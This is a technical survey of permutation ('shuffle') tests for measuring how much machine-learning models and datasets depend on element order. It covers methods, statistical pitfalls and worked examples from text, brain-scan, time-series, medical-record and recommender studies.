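In their study of pretraining, Sinha and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the entailment task MNLI, where it scored 86.1% on intact text. When they shuffled only the test text, it scored 68.1%, a test-time gap of 18.0 points. When they shuffled the fine-tuning text too, it scored 80.0%, a retrained gap of 6.1 points. Much of the larger gap probably arises because the model had not been fine-tuned on shuffled text, as in the similar results for BERT.

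The difference between the two gaps can reflect a change in which clue the model uses, as well as the unfamiliarity of shuffled sequences. In the earlier example with events A and B and a marker, the rule that checks whether A comes before B scores 100% on intact sequences and 50% on shuffled ones, a test-time gap of 50 points. A model trained on shuffled sequences can learn the marker rule instead and score 90%, so the retrained gap is only 10 points. The 40-point difference comes from the second model's use of the marker rather than from unfamiliarity, since the order rule works the same way on shuffled sequences as on intact ones.

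Fully shuffling each sequence with a fresh random order leaves only its bag of elements. If the models trained on intact and shuffled data were both the best possible, the retrained gap would equal the accuracy lost by using only the bag, as it does in this example. Real models fall short of the best possible accuracy, often by different amounts on intact and shuffled data, so the measured gap can be larger or smaller than this loss.

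| Test-time gap | Retrained gap | Most likely reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The model makes little use of order, and the contents are enough for this score | Order repeats what the contents already indicate, or the model failed to learn a useful kind of order |
| Large | Small | The model depends on the usual arrangement, but another model can do nearly as well without it | Unfamiliar input disrupts a model that makes little use of order |
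| Small | Large | Training on shuffled sequences went wrong | Intact training data make it easier to learn clues that do not depend on order |
| Large | Large | Order carries information that the contents lack | The shuffle also removed something else, such as which element the label refers to |

If the test-time gap is small, as in the third row, the model trained on intact sequences already classifies shuffled ones well. The architecture can therefore represent a good rule for shuffled sequences. If a model with the same architecture does much worse when trained directly on shuffled sequences, its training failed to find that rule.

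How much shuffling hurts performance depends on the model as well as the data. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a neural network, TG-CNN, that predicts hospital admissions from the events in elderly patients' records. Shuffling each patient's events at test time made its predictions worse, so the network did use order. But simpler models with static inputs did better than TG-CNN even when its events were in order. The network's reliance on order is therefore not evidence that predicting admissions requires it.

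### Shared and per-sequence permutations of brain scans

*Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (Caris, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of permutation matters. The study used existing brain scans of three people listening to podcasts. A decoder received seven consecutive scans, taken about two seconds apart, and ranked roughly 2,000 speech segments by how well they matched the middle scan. It succeeded if the right segment was in its top ten, which happens by chance 0.5% of the time.

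Caris and colleagues compared two decoders, training both from scratch for each condition. The Context MLP joins the seven scans into one long vector and feeds it to a fully connected layer, while NOEMA applies convolutions to scans close together in time. The last two rows of the table are the scores for scans in order, adjusted by the average changes they report.

| Input | Context MLP | NOEMA |
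|---|---|---|
| Middle scan only | 25.4% | 28.7% |
| Seven scans in order | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Seven scans, shared permutation | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Seven scans, per-sequence permutations | 22.8% | 24.2% |

The shared permutation made almost no difference to the Context MLP, as expected. The model's first layer computes W₁x₁ + ... + W₇x₇, with a separate weight matrix for each position. If scan 5 always arrives in position 1, the model can learn scan 5's weights in that position and compute the same sum. A small gap under a shared permutation therefore cannot show whether this decoder uses time. NOEMA lost 4.3 points because its convolutions combine nearby positions, and after the permutation those positions no longer held scans from neighbouring times.

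Per-sequence permutations lowered the Context MLP's score by 10.9 points and NOEMA's by 18.5. Caris and colleagues conclude that both decoders benefit from consistent temporal positions. That seems right, but both also did worse with seven shuffled scans than with the middle scan alone, probably because the target belongs to the middle scan and shuffling hides which scan that is. The large drop thus reflects the loss of both the pattern over time and the identity of the relevant scan. Shuffling only the other six scans would separate these two effects.

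It also matters when the permutations are drawn. In this experiment, each window of scans kept the same permutation throughout training, so the decoder saw only one arrangement of each window and could memorise that arrangement. Hessel and Schofield reduced this risk with BERT by reshuffling the text for every pass through the data.

### Retraining on shuffled contextual trajectories

A large retrained gap can also mislead if the second model learns badly. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, studied garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. They gave RoBERTa each sentence in pieces that grew by one word at a time, and recorded how far and in which direction its summary vector moved with each added word. This series of moves is the sentence's contextual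 trajectory.

A small convolutional network then classified trajectories as coming from garden-path sentences or from unambiguous versions. Averaged over 100 random starts, its accuracy was about 98.5% on validation data and 99.8% on a second dataset. When Storer and Zimmerman shuffled the moves within each trajectory and retrained the network, its validation accuracy averaged about 56%. They conclude that the original classifier relied on order.

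The gap of more than 40 points makes this plausible, but the shuffled moves may contain more information than the retrained network, which scored 56%, was able to use. That network quickly overfitted, memorising its training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Its design and training settings were unchanged, and its first convolution looks at five neighbouring moves, which are a random selection after a shuffle. A network that adds the moves together would be a fairer test of what information remains without order. In any order, the moves sum to the final summary vector minus the first, so such a network would still receive the overall change in RoBERTa's representation.

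The moves are shuffled after RoBERTa has read the words in their normal order, so each move may still contain information about word order even after the trajectory is shuffled. The experiment therefore tests whether the small network uses the order of the moves, not whether RoBERTa uses the order of the words. The retrained network is also a different model from the original, so shuffling the original network's input at test time would give more direct evidence of what the original relied on.

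### Order that survives a shuffle

Even a full shuffle leaves some order intact. Two neighbouring elements stay adjacent and in the same order with probability 1/n, because treating them as a single block leaves (n − 1)! possible arrangements out of n!. That probability falls from 20% in a sequence of five elements to 2% in one of fifty. But a sequence has n − 1 such pairs, so on average (n − 1)/n of them survive, or about one at any length. In long sequences, about 63% of shuffles keep at least one pair. One surviving pair matters much more in a five-word question than in a fifty-word paragraph, so the gaps between results on original and shuffled input are hard to compare across datasets with different sequence lengths. Relations over longer distances survive more often, since any two elements keep their relative order in half of all shuffles.

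Shuffling intact blocks preserves far more order than shuffling individual elements. If we cut 20 elements into blocks of four, 15 of the 19 neighbouring pairs lie inside a block and always survive. A small drop in performance may then mean only that the model relies mainly on the order of neighbouring elements. Repeated elements cause a different problem. If 18 of 20 transactions are identical, most shuffles produce a sequence very like the original.

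Shuffling the elements of a sequence can also leave the order within each element intact. Zare (2026), in *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations*, tried to predict how strongly fluctuations in the brain's alpha rhythm persist over time, a property that exists only in the order of the measurements. Pretrained models turned each four-minute recording into a series of vectors, and Zare trained networks on these vectors in their original order or shuffled. One of the models, CBraMod, produced a vector for every four seconds. With its vectors, the network explained 22.5% of the variation between people when they were in order and an average of 15.1% when they were shuffled.

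The network kept two thirds of its score after the shuffle, even though the target depends entirely on order. One reason may be that the shuffle preserved the order within each four-second stretch. Another may be that the network picked up other characteristics of the person, since people with dementia had lower target values on average. A small drop in score after shuffling is therefore not proof that order is irrelevant. Shuffled text can also keep some local order, though on a smaller scale, as Abdou and colleagues found when pieces of split words stayed together.

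Overlapping windows can also preserve information about order after shuffling. Suppose each element is a four-second audio clip, and a new clip starts every second. Neighbouring clips then share three seconds of sound, and a model can use this overlap to identify which clips were neighbours. Using clips that do not overlap removes this cue, although a continuous voice or melody may still connect them.

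Timestamps are the most obvious way for the original order to remain available after shuffling. In *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) predicted whether an internet route visible at one monitoring point would change within 30 seconds. The input included a list of up to five recent route updates from another monitoring point, each with its age. If the updates are shuffled together with their ages, a model can still recover their order from the ages, so they also ran a comparison without ages. The table shows how much chronological order improved log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions.

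| Chronological order compared with | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| The same updates in random order | 2.58% | 1.20% |
| The same updates sorted by a fixed rule | 0.96% | −0.32% |

Sorting discards the chronology just as shuffling does, but it arranges the same contents in the same way every time. Chronological order has a much smaller advantage over sorted order than over shuffled order, and for the trees the remaining difference could be zero. Random order evidently harms these models partly by making the contents of each position inconsistent, as it did for the Context MLP. A sorted list is therefore a fairer order-free baseline than a shuffled one for models that treat each position separately.

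### Results that cannot change

Some models and statistics give the same result after any shuffle because of how they work. For example, an attention model with mean pooling, no mask and no position information always has a test-time gap of zero, which we can tell from its design without running the test.

A summary statistic can also ignore order. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tried to predict wrong answers from signs of instability in a language model's reasoning. They scored each step on the model's uncertainty and on how much its predictions had changed since the previous step, then used the highest score in the whole text as the predictor. Its AUC, the probability that a wrong answer has a higher value than a right one, was 0.657. Shuffling the scores left the AUC at 0.657, because the maximum of a list does not depend on its order.

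Timing still mattered, so an unchanged AUC for the overall maximum would not have shown that the order of the steps was irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues took the maximum over only the first 50 steps, shuffling reduced the AUC from 0.664 to 0.617. In a separate set of 100 texts, the model answered correctly in 46% of those where instability peaked in the first quarter, but only 14% of those where it peaked in the second half.

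### Accuracy, agreement and distance

Accuracy, agreement and distance between embeddings can lead to different conclusions about the same shuffle. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, while agreement is the share that stay the same after shuffling, whether or not they are correct. If a classifier with two labels is 80% accurate both before and after shuffling, its agreement could be anywhere from 100%, where it makes the same errors as before, to 60%, where it corrects every original error and makes an equal number of new ones. In the 60% case, the classifier is quite sensitive to order even though the test-time gap is zero.

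Agreement is also high when a model gives nearly every input the same label. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the two labels. Agreement and accuracy are identical in their results because they used only examples that the model had classified correctly before shuffling.

A third option is to measure how far the pooled vector, or embedding, moves from e(x) to e(πx). The distance needs a reference point, such as the distance between paraphrases or between unrelated sequences. Even then it does not determine what happens to the label. A linear classifier with weights w changes its score by

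w · (e(πx) − e(x))

If shuffling the input moves its embedding at right angles to the linear classifier's weight vector w, the classifier's score doesn't change, however far the embedding moves. A much smaller movement along w can change the label. A large distance between the original and shuffled embeddings therefore shows that the encoder responds to order, but we have to compare the predicted labels to see whether that response changes the answer.

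Whether shuffling appears to help or hurt a model can depend on the performance measure. TG-CNN performed worse overall on shuffled records, but its recall rose, so it identified a larger share of the patients who went into hospital. The hospitalisation study suggests that recall rose because the network normally gives too little weight to early events. A simpler possibility is that unfamiliar sequences raised the network's risk scores in general, so more patients crossed a fixed threshold. A threshold-independent measure, such as AUC, would help to distinguish these explanations.

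### Repeated shuffles and other sources of variation

A single shuffle may happen to preserve or break an important pair, so it is better to shuffle each sequence many times and average the results. In the hospitalisation study, the researchers shuffled the histories of about 63,000 patients 50 times. That gives a precise average over shuffles, but all 50 results come from the same patients and the same trained network, so the variation among them does not show how much the result would change with new patients or a new training run.

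For the EEG recordings, Zare repeated the shuffle K = 150 times and calculated the fraction

(1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the intact order) / (K + 1)

With 150 shuffles, the smallest possible fraction is 1/151, or about 0.0066, and CBraMod reached it in one setting. With 19 shuffles, the minimum would be 0.05. Zare does not treat the fraction as a p-value, because that would require every order of the vectors to be equally likely if the effect were absent. Real recordings drift, and neighbouring moments resemble each other, so the orders are not equally likely even without the effect. A small fraction shows that the network performed unusually well with the intact order, but not which feature of the order was responsible.

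Training settings can matter more than the choice of shuffle. For vectors from another model, BIOT, intact order raised R² by 0.015 with training batches of 128 recordings and by 0.063 with batches of 32. Across 12 combinations of data split and random start, intact order helped in four with the larger batches and eight with the smaller ones. For CBraMod, it helped in ten and twelve, respectively. Retraining only once per condition would therefore give a nearly uninformative estimate of the gap here.

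To estimate uncertainty about new data, we should resample independent units, which might be patients, speakers or recording sessions rather than individual windows. Liu and colleagues resampled whole 30-minute stretches of internet traffic, because predictions made a few seconds apart tend to be right or wrong together.

With enough data, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance. Thäns and Latoschik (2026), in *Beyond Mean Frametime*, examined how long a virtual-reality game took to produce each frame on ten kinds of headset. They summarised each recording with 24 features and tested whether the averages differed between headsets. With 165,140 recordings, all 45 pairs of headsets differed significantly both before and after they shuffled the frame times within each recording, but shuffling reduced a measure of overall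 separation from 0.313 to 0.247. In 6,740 recordings of the same song at the same difficulty, shuffling reduced that measure from 0.671 to 0.375 and the number of significant pairs from 41 to 29.

Thäns and Latoschik also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the headset labels and leaves the recordings intact. This tests whether the features differ between headsets at all, whereas shuffling the frame times tests how much their order contributes to the difference.

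### Equivalence testing

Finding "no significant difference" after a shuffle is not evidence that order makes no difference. Suppose we test a classifier on 200 sequences. It labels 14 correctly only when they are intact and 8 correctly only when they are shuffled, and its result on the rest does not change. Accuracy has fallen by three percentage points. If b and c are these two counts and N is the number of sequences, the standard error of the drop is approximately

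√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

or 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 7.6 points, so the drop is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of seven points.

An equivalence test is more useful. Before running the experiment, we choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, for example two points. We then test whether the data rule out both a drop and a gain of more than two points. At the usual 5% level, they do if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. Here it runs from −0.8 to 6.8, so we have shown neither a difference nor equivalence. If the same proportions held in 5,000 sequences, the interval would be 2.2 to 3.8, and we could conclude that the drop exceeds the margin.

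Small samples make equivalence hard to establish. The Context MLP's average change of 0.33 points under a shared permutation comes from three people. This result would show equivalence within two points only if the standard deviation of their individual changes were below about one point.

### Controls in which order alone decides

A small gap between performance on ordered and shuffled input is informative only if the experiment could have detected a large one. LaBraM, another of Zare's EEG models, did worse than predicting the average, whether its vectors were in order or shuffled. The model was already predicting poorly before the shuffle, so Zare treats the result as uninformative.

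A positive control can test whether the model can learn from order. We make two copies of each real sequence, one with event A before event B and one with the two swapped, and give the copies opposite labels. Both copies contain the same events, so every permutation-invariant classifier scores exactly 50%. If the model learns this task with the same settings and amount of data as the real task, it can use at least this kind of order. If it fails, a small gap between original and shuffled input on the real task may only reflect the limits of the model or its training.

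An easy control can still give false confidence, because the real task may involve subtler patterns. Making order decisive in only some of the control sequences reduces this risk. In the earlier example with reversible sentences, order mattered in 4% of cases and ignoring it lowered a classifier's accuracy by two points. If an experiment cannot detect a planted effect of that size, a real effect of the same size could also go unnoticed.

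Existing datasets can also serve as controls in which the label depends on order. Sentence pairs in PAWS share most of their words, and Sinha and colleagues found that shuffling reduced accuracy on the dataset from 94.5% to 62.2%, a much larger drop than on MNLI. An experiment that retrains the model on shuffled sequences also needs a control in which the contents alone determine the label. If the model cannot learn even that task from shuffled sequences, its failure on the real task is not evidence that order matters.

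### A procedure for a shuffle test

1. Decide whether the question is about a trained model or about the data. Use a test-time shuffle for the first and a retrained shuffle for the second. Choose the performance measure and the margin for equivalence now.
2. Check whether the model is permutation-invariant by design. Look for order that a shuffle would leave behind, such as timestamps, overlapping windows or order inside each element.
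3. Build a positive control from the same kind of sequences, with order decisive in a known share of them. Confirm that the model and the planned sample size can detect it.
4. Record the score on intact sequences, the score from guessing and the score of a good order-free model. If the intact score is close to guessing, stop, because the gap will not be informative.
5. Shuffle each test sequence at least 20 times. Record accuracy, agreement and the number of surviving neighbour pairs, and average over the shuffles of each sequence before calculating uncertainty.
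6. Train several new models on shuffled sequences and several on intact ones. Reshuffle for every pass through the training data, and tune the settings separately for each condition.
7. If either gap is large, repeat the test with shuffles within windows, shuffles of intact blocks and reversal to find out which kind of order matters. Where the label depends on one particular element, keep that element in place.
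8. Report both gaps with confidence intervals based on independent units, and compare the intervals with the margin.
9. If both gaps are small, test the original model on conflict cases, in which the contents suggest one label and the order makes another correct.

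## Which datasets reward the use of order

Models can do fairly well on most GLUE tasks with the words shuffled. Shuffle tests on standard datasets of measurements, card payments and medical events give widely varying results, though order might seem to matter more there because each entry has a definite time.

### A shared permutation of time series

The UCR archive is the standard collection for testing classifiers of time series, which are sequences of numerical measurements. It contains 128 datasets, and in 112 of them all the series have the same length. *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2025) asks how many of these 112 reward the use of temporal information. By temporal information, the researchers mean relations between nearby values, such as a characteristic shape, that hold regardless of where in the series the values occur.

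They rearranged all the training and test series in a dataset with one shared permutation, then retrained two classifiers on the result. MiniRocket slides convolution filters along the series, and Catch22 summarises each series with 22 statistics, most of which depend on the order of the values. Each classifier had five runs with different data splits and permutations. Zhang and colleagues selected a dataset as barely affected if its mean accuracy did not fall, or if

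|A(intact) − A(permuted)| ≤ s(intact) + s(permuted)

where A is the mean accuracy over the five runs and s is its standard deviation.

The rule selected 38 datasets for MiniRocket and 36 for Catch22, about a third of the total. With twice the allowance for variation, the numbers rose to 55 and 56, about half. But the rule is lenient. If accuracy falls from 90% to 86% and the standard deviations are 2 and 3 points, the dataset still counts as barely affected. Noisy datasets meet the rule most easily, so these figures don't show that the permutation made no difference. For each classifier, accuracy was at least as high after the permutation on 12 datasets, which is stronger evidence.

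A shared permutation also preserves a lot of information. If every series in class A is 5, 0, 0, 0 and every series in class B is 0, 0, 0, 5, the 5 still falls in a different position for each class after the permutation.

| Version | Class A | Class B | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 | 100% |
| Shared permutation | 0 0 5 0 | 0 5 0 0 | 100% |
| Per-sequence permutations | 5 in a random place | 5 in a random place | 50% |

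This dataset would count as barely affected, yet a bag of its values cannot separate the classes, because series in both classes contain one 5 and three 0s. As with the Context MLP and the brain scans, a retrained classifier can learn the new positions. Catch22 does not look up individual positions, but it can also benefit, because a statistic that compares neighbouring values in the permuted series compares the same pairs of original positions every time.

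The result therefore shows that many UCR tasks can be solved without local patterns, but not that a bag of values is enough. To test whether it is, we would have to retrain the classifiers with a separate permutation for each series.

Zhang and colleagues think their result is mainly due to alignment. In the Strawberry dataset, for example, each series is a spectrum, and each position always holds the intensity at the same wavelength. The positions work like the columns of a table, whose order makes no difference as long as it is the same in every row. In the UMD dataset, the shapes that distinguish the classes vary little and occur in nearly, though not exactly, the same place. Rotation Forest, a classifier for ordinary tables, came within the same margin of HIVE-COTE 2, a leading time-series classifier, on 44 of the 112 datasets.

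### Breaking the alignment

Zhang and colleagues then built a version of the archive, UCR Augmented, in which position is a less reliable guide. They added l extra values to every series, putting a random number of them at the start and the rest at the end. The added values begin at the series' own first or last value and drift away from it in small random steps. If l is 20, a pattern can start up to 20 places later than before.

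Seven classifiers were tested with padding between 10% and 50% of the original series length. All seven lost accuracy even at 10%. Rotation Forest lost the most and fell significantly behind the rest. The Canonical Interval Forest, which examines the same intervals in every series, also dropped sharply in the rankings. The Shapelet Transform, which checks whether certain short shapes occur anywhere in the series, lost the least. With 10% padding, MiniRocket was no longer significantly better than the Shapelet Transform.

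This benchmark penalises classifiers that rely on fixed positions, but it does not necessarily reward those that use order. Padding changes the positions of values in a series much more than it changes the bag of values, because the added values are close to ones already there. A classifier that used only the bag might therefore do well on some of the padded datasets, but none of the seven classifiers works that way. The Shapelet Transform ignores the large-scale arrangement because it records that a shape occurred but not where. Like a bag of n-grams, it uses order only within short stretches.

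### Where the archive's tasks come from

A dataset's score also matters less if nobody needs the label. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 UCR datasets back to their sources. The title refers to recordings that researchers made to find out whether airway pressure could reveal bleeding in pigs. In the archive, the task is instead to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording.

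| Type of data | Real prediction task | Artificial task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured over time | 38 | 33 | 71 |
| Ordered, but not in time | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Synthetic | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Only 38 of the 128 datasets involve a real task about measurements over time. The 49 in the middle row include spectra and the outlines of objects in images. Their elements have an order, but ideas such as trend or rhythm don't apply to wavelengths or outlines. The artificial tasks include telling apart heartbeats recorded from one person on two different dates.

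An artificial task can still depend on order, so the audit doesn't show how many datasets reward it. But it does suggest another reason why permuting the series sometimes has little effect. In 17 datasets, at least one test series is an exact copy of a training series, and in PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series are such copies. A shared permutation rearranges both copies in the same way, so they still match, and a classifier that has memorized the training series can label the test series. The new splits that Zhang and colleagues used do not remove the copies.

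### Event sequences

Unlike most time series, bank transactions, clicks and hospital measurements come at irregular intervals and often mix numbers with categories. *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models on ten datasets in which each sequence has a single label. Seven contain real event sequences, two ordinary time series and one simulated pendulums.

The simplest model is a three-layer perceptron, which combines all the event vectors into one before classifying it. One of the best is a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. Osin and colleagues shuffled the test sequences for all nine models, moving any times along with the events. They kept the last event in place because some models compute their output from the final state. They also removed the times from the GRU's input and retrained it on both intact and shuffled sequences. The last three columns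 give the percentage change from the original GRU's score.

| Dataset and label | Perceptron | GRU | GRU, shuffled at test time | GRU retrained without times, intact | GRU retrained without times, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBD: purchases of bank products | 0.809 | 0.827 | −0.1% | −0.9% | −1.0% |
| Retail: shopper's age group | 0.526 | 0.543 | −2.3% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Age: cardholder's age group | 0.581 | 0.626 | −1.2% | −0.4% | +0.6% |
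| Taobao: payment in the next week | 0.659 | 0.713 | −0.7% | −3.9% | −1.5% |
| BPI17: acceptance of a loan offer | 0.737 | 0.754 | −4.5% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| PhysioNet 2012: death of a patient | 0.835 | 0.846 | −1.5% | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| MIMIC-III: death of a patient | 0.881 | 0.901 | −4.2% | −0.3% | −1.3% |
| Pendulum: amount of damping | 0.186 | 0.683 | −76.1% | −59.4% | −63.9% |
| ArabicDigits: spoken digit | 0.760 | 0.975 | −46.9% | 0.0% | −1.3% |
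| ElectricDevices: type of appliance | 0.437 | 0.741 | −69.5% | 0.0% | −16.0% |

The scores are accuracies for Retail, Age and the last three datasets, and AUC for the others.

On the seven datasets of real events, order makes little difference to the GRU in either test. The perceptron is within 5% of the best model on five of them and within 9% on the other two. On PhysioNet 2012, all nine models score between 0.835 and 0.846, and Osin and colleagues doubt that the dataset is useful for comparing models.

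The two kinds of shuffle test can give very different results, as the two time-series datasets show. On ArabicDigits, the GRU loses 47% of its accuracy when only the test sequences are shuffled, but about 1% when it also trains on shuffled sequences. Removing the times made almost no difference on this dataset, so that does not explain the contrast. A likely explanation is that the ten digits differ enough in their sounds for a model to recognise each digit with its sounds in any order, but a model that has learned the usual order does much worse when that order changes.

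On ElectricDevices, the losses are 69% and 16%. The first brings accuracy down to about 23%, below the largest class's 27% share of the training data. Much of that loss must come from unfamiliar input, since a model that always predicted the largest class could do about as well. The retrained GRU reaches about 62%, compared with 74% on intact sequences. This 12-point difference is the clearest sign in the table that order itself improves accuracy, though Osin and colleagues did not retune the GRU for shuffled data, which may have enlarged the difference.

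These results also show that the perceptron can underestimate how much class information a bag contains. It scores only 44% on ElectricDevices, 18 points below the GRU trained on shuffled sequences, possibly because its first step transforms each number linearly. If the model then averages the results, it keeps only the mean of the power readings. An appliance that switches between zero and full power could have the same mean as one that runs steadily at half power, even though their bags of readings are completely different.

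#### Times and positions in the pendulum data

Osin and colleagues created the pendulum dataset to test whether models can follow changes over time. Each sequence gives a swinging pendulum's coordinates at irregular times, and the label is one of ten levels of damping, the resistance that slows it down. Most of the information comes from the times, although their shuffle tests seem to show that the order of the events is essential. Without the times, the GRU's accuracy falls from 68% to about 28%, even when the events are in order. Shuffling the events as well lowers it only to about 25%.

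The Transformer had no position embeddings on this dataset, so shuffling the events had no effect on it, yet it scored 65.8%. It presumably used the times attached to the events, which give their order and spacing. A bag of events is therefore nearly enough for this task, but only if the events include their times as well as their coordinates.

Times mattered much less for the real events than for the pendulum. In another test, Osin and colleagues gave random times in ascending order to mTAND and PrimeNet, two models that make special use of time. The models' scores fell by less than 1% on the seven real event datasets, but by 57% and 66% on the pendulum.

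Some models depend on the order of events without benefiting from it. On Retail, shuffling the test sequences lowered the accuracy of mTAND, PrimeNet and ConvTran by 26% to 29%, while the GRU lost only 2%. Yet all three were slightly less accurate than the GRU on intact sequences. Testing only ConvTran on shuffled sequences would have wrongly suggested that predicting a shopper's age group requires the order of the purchases.

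### Medical records

The order of events in a medical record can matter for treatment, since a drug taken before a symptom may have caused it. But many predictions concern a patient's general health. *Predictability Bounds of Electronic Health Records* (2015) examined how well a patient's past diseases predict the next one. Shuffling the diseases within each patient's record reduced predictability only marginally. The researchers attributed this to the same group of diseases often appearing in different orders in different patients.

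*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TG-CNN, the network that did worse with shuffled events, with a random forest and LASSO, two models that use only whether each condition or prescription appears in a patient's history. A random forest combines many decision trees, and LASSO is a form of logistic regression that gives most uninformative features a weight of zero. The table gives each model's AUC for predicting an emergency admission within a year.

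| Model | Uses order and dates | Cross-validation on 570,125 patients | Test on 63,347 other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | No | 0.705 | 0.733 |
| Random forest | No | 0.734 | 0.710 |
| TG-CNN | Yes | 0.712 | 0.702 |

An order-free model comes first in both evaluations. The ranking changes between them, perhaps because the researchers weighted the classes differently, so the small gaps between models are not very reliable. The researchers suggest that the risk of admission depends mostly on which conditions a patient has and which medicines they take. Record-keeping may also contribute. British general practices often record a chronic condition fully at the first diagnosis and not at later visits, so the date of an entry can be a poor guide to when the condition mattered. TG-CNN may also have been poorly trained, since it reached its lowest validation loss after a single pass through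 the data.

Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, found a similar pattern on eight tasks with American hospital data, such as predicting a long stay or a first diagnosis of lupus. They counted how often each of 388 categories of diagnosis and drug appeared in a patient's record and gave the counts to standard classifiers for tabular data. They compared these classifiers with CLMBR, a transformer pretrained on sequences of medical events, and with a system in which one language model summarises the record and another classifies the summary. When they used each patient's earliest label, the counts gave the best AUC on five tasks, the summaries on three and CLMBR on none.

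However, these counts are not strictly a bag of events, because Gao and colleagues counted events from the past year separately from older ones, which preserves some information about time. The five counts that most influenced the predictions all came from the past year. The result therefore suggests that knowing roughly how recent an event was can be enough, not that time is irrelevant. CLMBR also received the original codes rather than the 388 broader categories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

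More precise times seem to add little to models that already use order. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) compared models given only the order of events with models also given the times, encoded in several ways. Two of the encodings raised the AUC by 0.003 on average, and a third lowered it by 0.003.

Some medical predictions may benefit more from sequences. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025) reports that a transformer using the sequence of diagnoses and medicines predicted cancer better than a "bag-of-events" model. The researchers attribute the improvement to the timing of events and to combinations of diseases and medicines. An order-free model can also respond to combinations, so only the timing requires a sequence. Retraining the transformer on shuffled input would help to separate the two effects.

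### Recommendation data

A sequential recommender uses the items a user has chosen so far to predict the next one. It gives one answer for the whole history, much like a classifier that assigns a sequence one of thousands of labels. In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) tested whether 15 datasets used to compare such systems reward the use of order. They trained two recommenders, the attention-based SASRec and the recurrent GRU4Rec, on intact histories. They then shuffled the test histories and measured the change in NDCG@10, a score that is higher when the correct item appears nearer the top of a list of ten. The table shows eight of the datasets and how many of the 130 papers they surveyed used each one.

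| Dataset | Domain | Papers | SASRec | GRU4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30Music | Music | 5 | −92% | −96% |
| ML-20m | Films | 14 | −61% | −67% |
| Beauty | Shopping | 45 | −43% | −26% |
| Steam | Games | 13 | −12% | −9% |
| Gowalla | Social network | 12 | −8% | −2% |
| Foursquare | Social network | 6 | −5% | 0% |
| RetailRocket | Shopping | 10 | −2% | −5% |
| Yelp | Social network | 25 | +5% | −7% |

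Klenitskiy and colleagues conclude that the last five datasets in the table have weak sequential structure, and they question whether researchers should use them to evaluate sequential recommenders. Yelp is one of the five, and 25 of the 130 papers used it.

A test that needs no trained model supports this conclusion. It counts the pairs of items in which one often directly follows the other, before and after shuffling the histories. In 30Music, shuffling reduced the number of such pairs from 273,654 to about 464. In Gowalla, the number fell only from 26,181 to 11,486, so chance could account for many of the original pairs. The test is less informative for Yelp, which had only 30 pairs before shuffling.

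A small drop can also result from a weak model. On Foursquare, GRU4Rec recommended exactly the same items before and after shuffling, so it was ignoring order completely. But it found the correct item for only 11% of users. It had learned little from this dataset, so its result isn't evidence that the dataset has no order to learn. SASRec provides better evidence because it was more accurate. It found the correct item for 35% of users before shuffling and 33% after.

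A large drop in performance after shuffling can also be hard to interpret. A recommender may rely heavily on the user's latest choice, and a full shuffle usually puts a different item last. We would need to shuffle only the earlier items to find out whether their order matters too.

How researchers filter the data can change the result. Klenitskiy and colleagues normally removed users and items with fewer than five interactions. When they instead removed only users with fewer than two interactions, SASRec's performance drop from shuffling shrank from 38% to 6% on a video game dataset and from 32% to 10% on a sports product dataset. Many of the added histories contain only two or three items, so there is little order to disturb.

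In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) used the item-pair test to sort 89 datasets by how sequential they are. They compared 14 recommenders and found that their ranking depends on the datasets' properties. The choice of datasets can therefore affect whether a new recommender looks like an improvement.

Even where order helps, some models gain nothing from it. In *Lost in Sequence*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained recommenders on shuffled histories and tested them on intact ones. Compared with training on intact histories, this lowered SASRec's NDCG@10 by 4% to 8% across three shopping datasets. Four recommenders based on large language models lost at most about 3%, and one of them, LLaRA, did better with shuffled training on all three datasets. Testing only LLaRA would have suggested that the datasets contain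 no useful order.

They then built a language-model recommender, LLM-SRec, that learns to reproduce SASRec's representations of users. It scored higher than all the other models, and its score fell by 5% to 7% when it was trained on shuffled histories, so it seems to use order. But order explains only part of its advantage, because even after training on shuffled histories, LLM-SRec scored higher on every dataset than any other model trained on intact ones.

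### One dataset, two labels

Whether order matters can depend on the label even when the sequences come from the same source. EBES uses click records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, to predict whether a user will make a payment in the following week. Shuffling the clicks made almost no difference to the GRU. In *How to Model Human Actions Distribution with Event Sequence Data*, Surkov, Osin and colleagues (2025) used Taobao records to predict the categories of a user's next events and measured how much a full shuffle increased perplexity.

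| Dataset | Type of sequence | Perplexity after shuffling, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| MBD | Bank transactions | 1.02 |
| Age | Card payments | 1.24 |
| Retail | Purchases | 1.27 |
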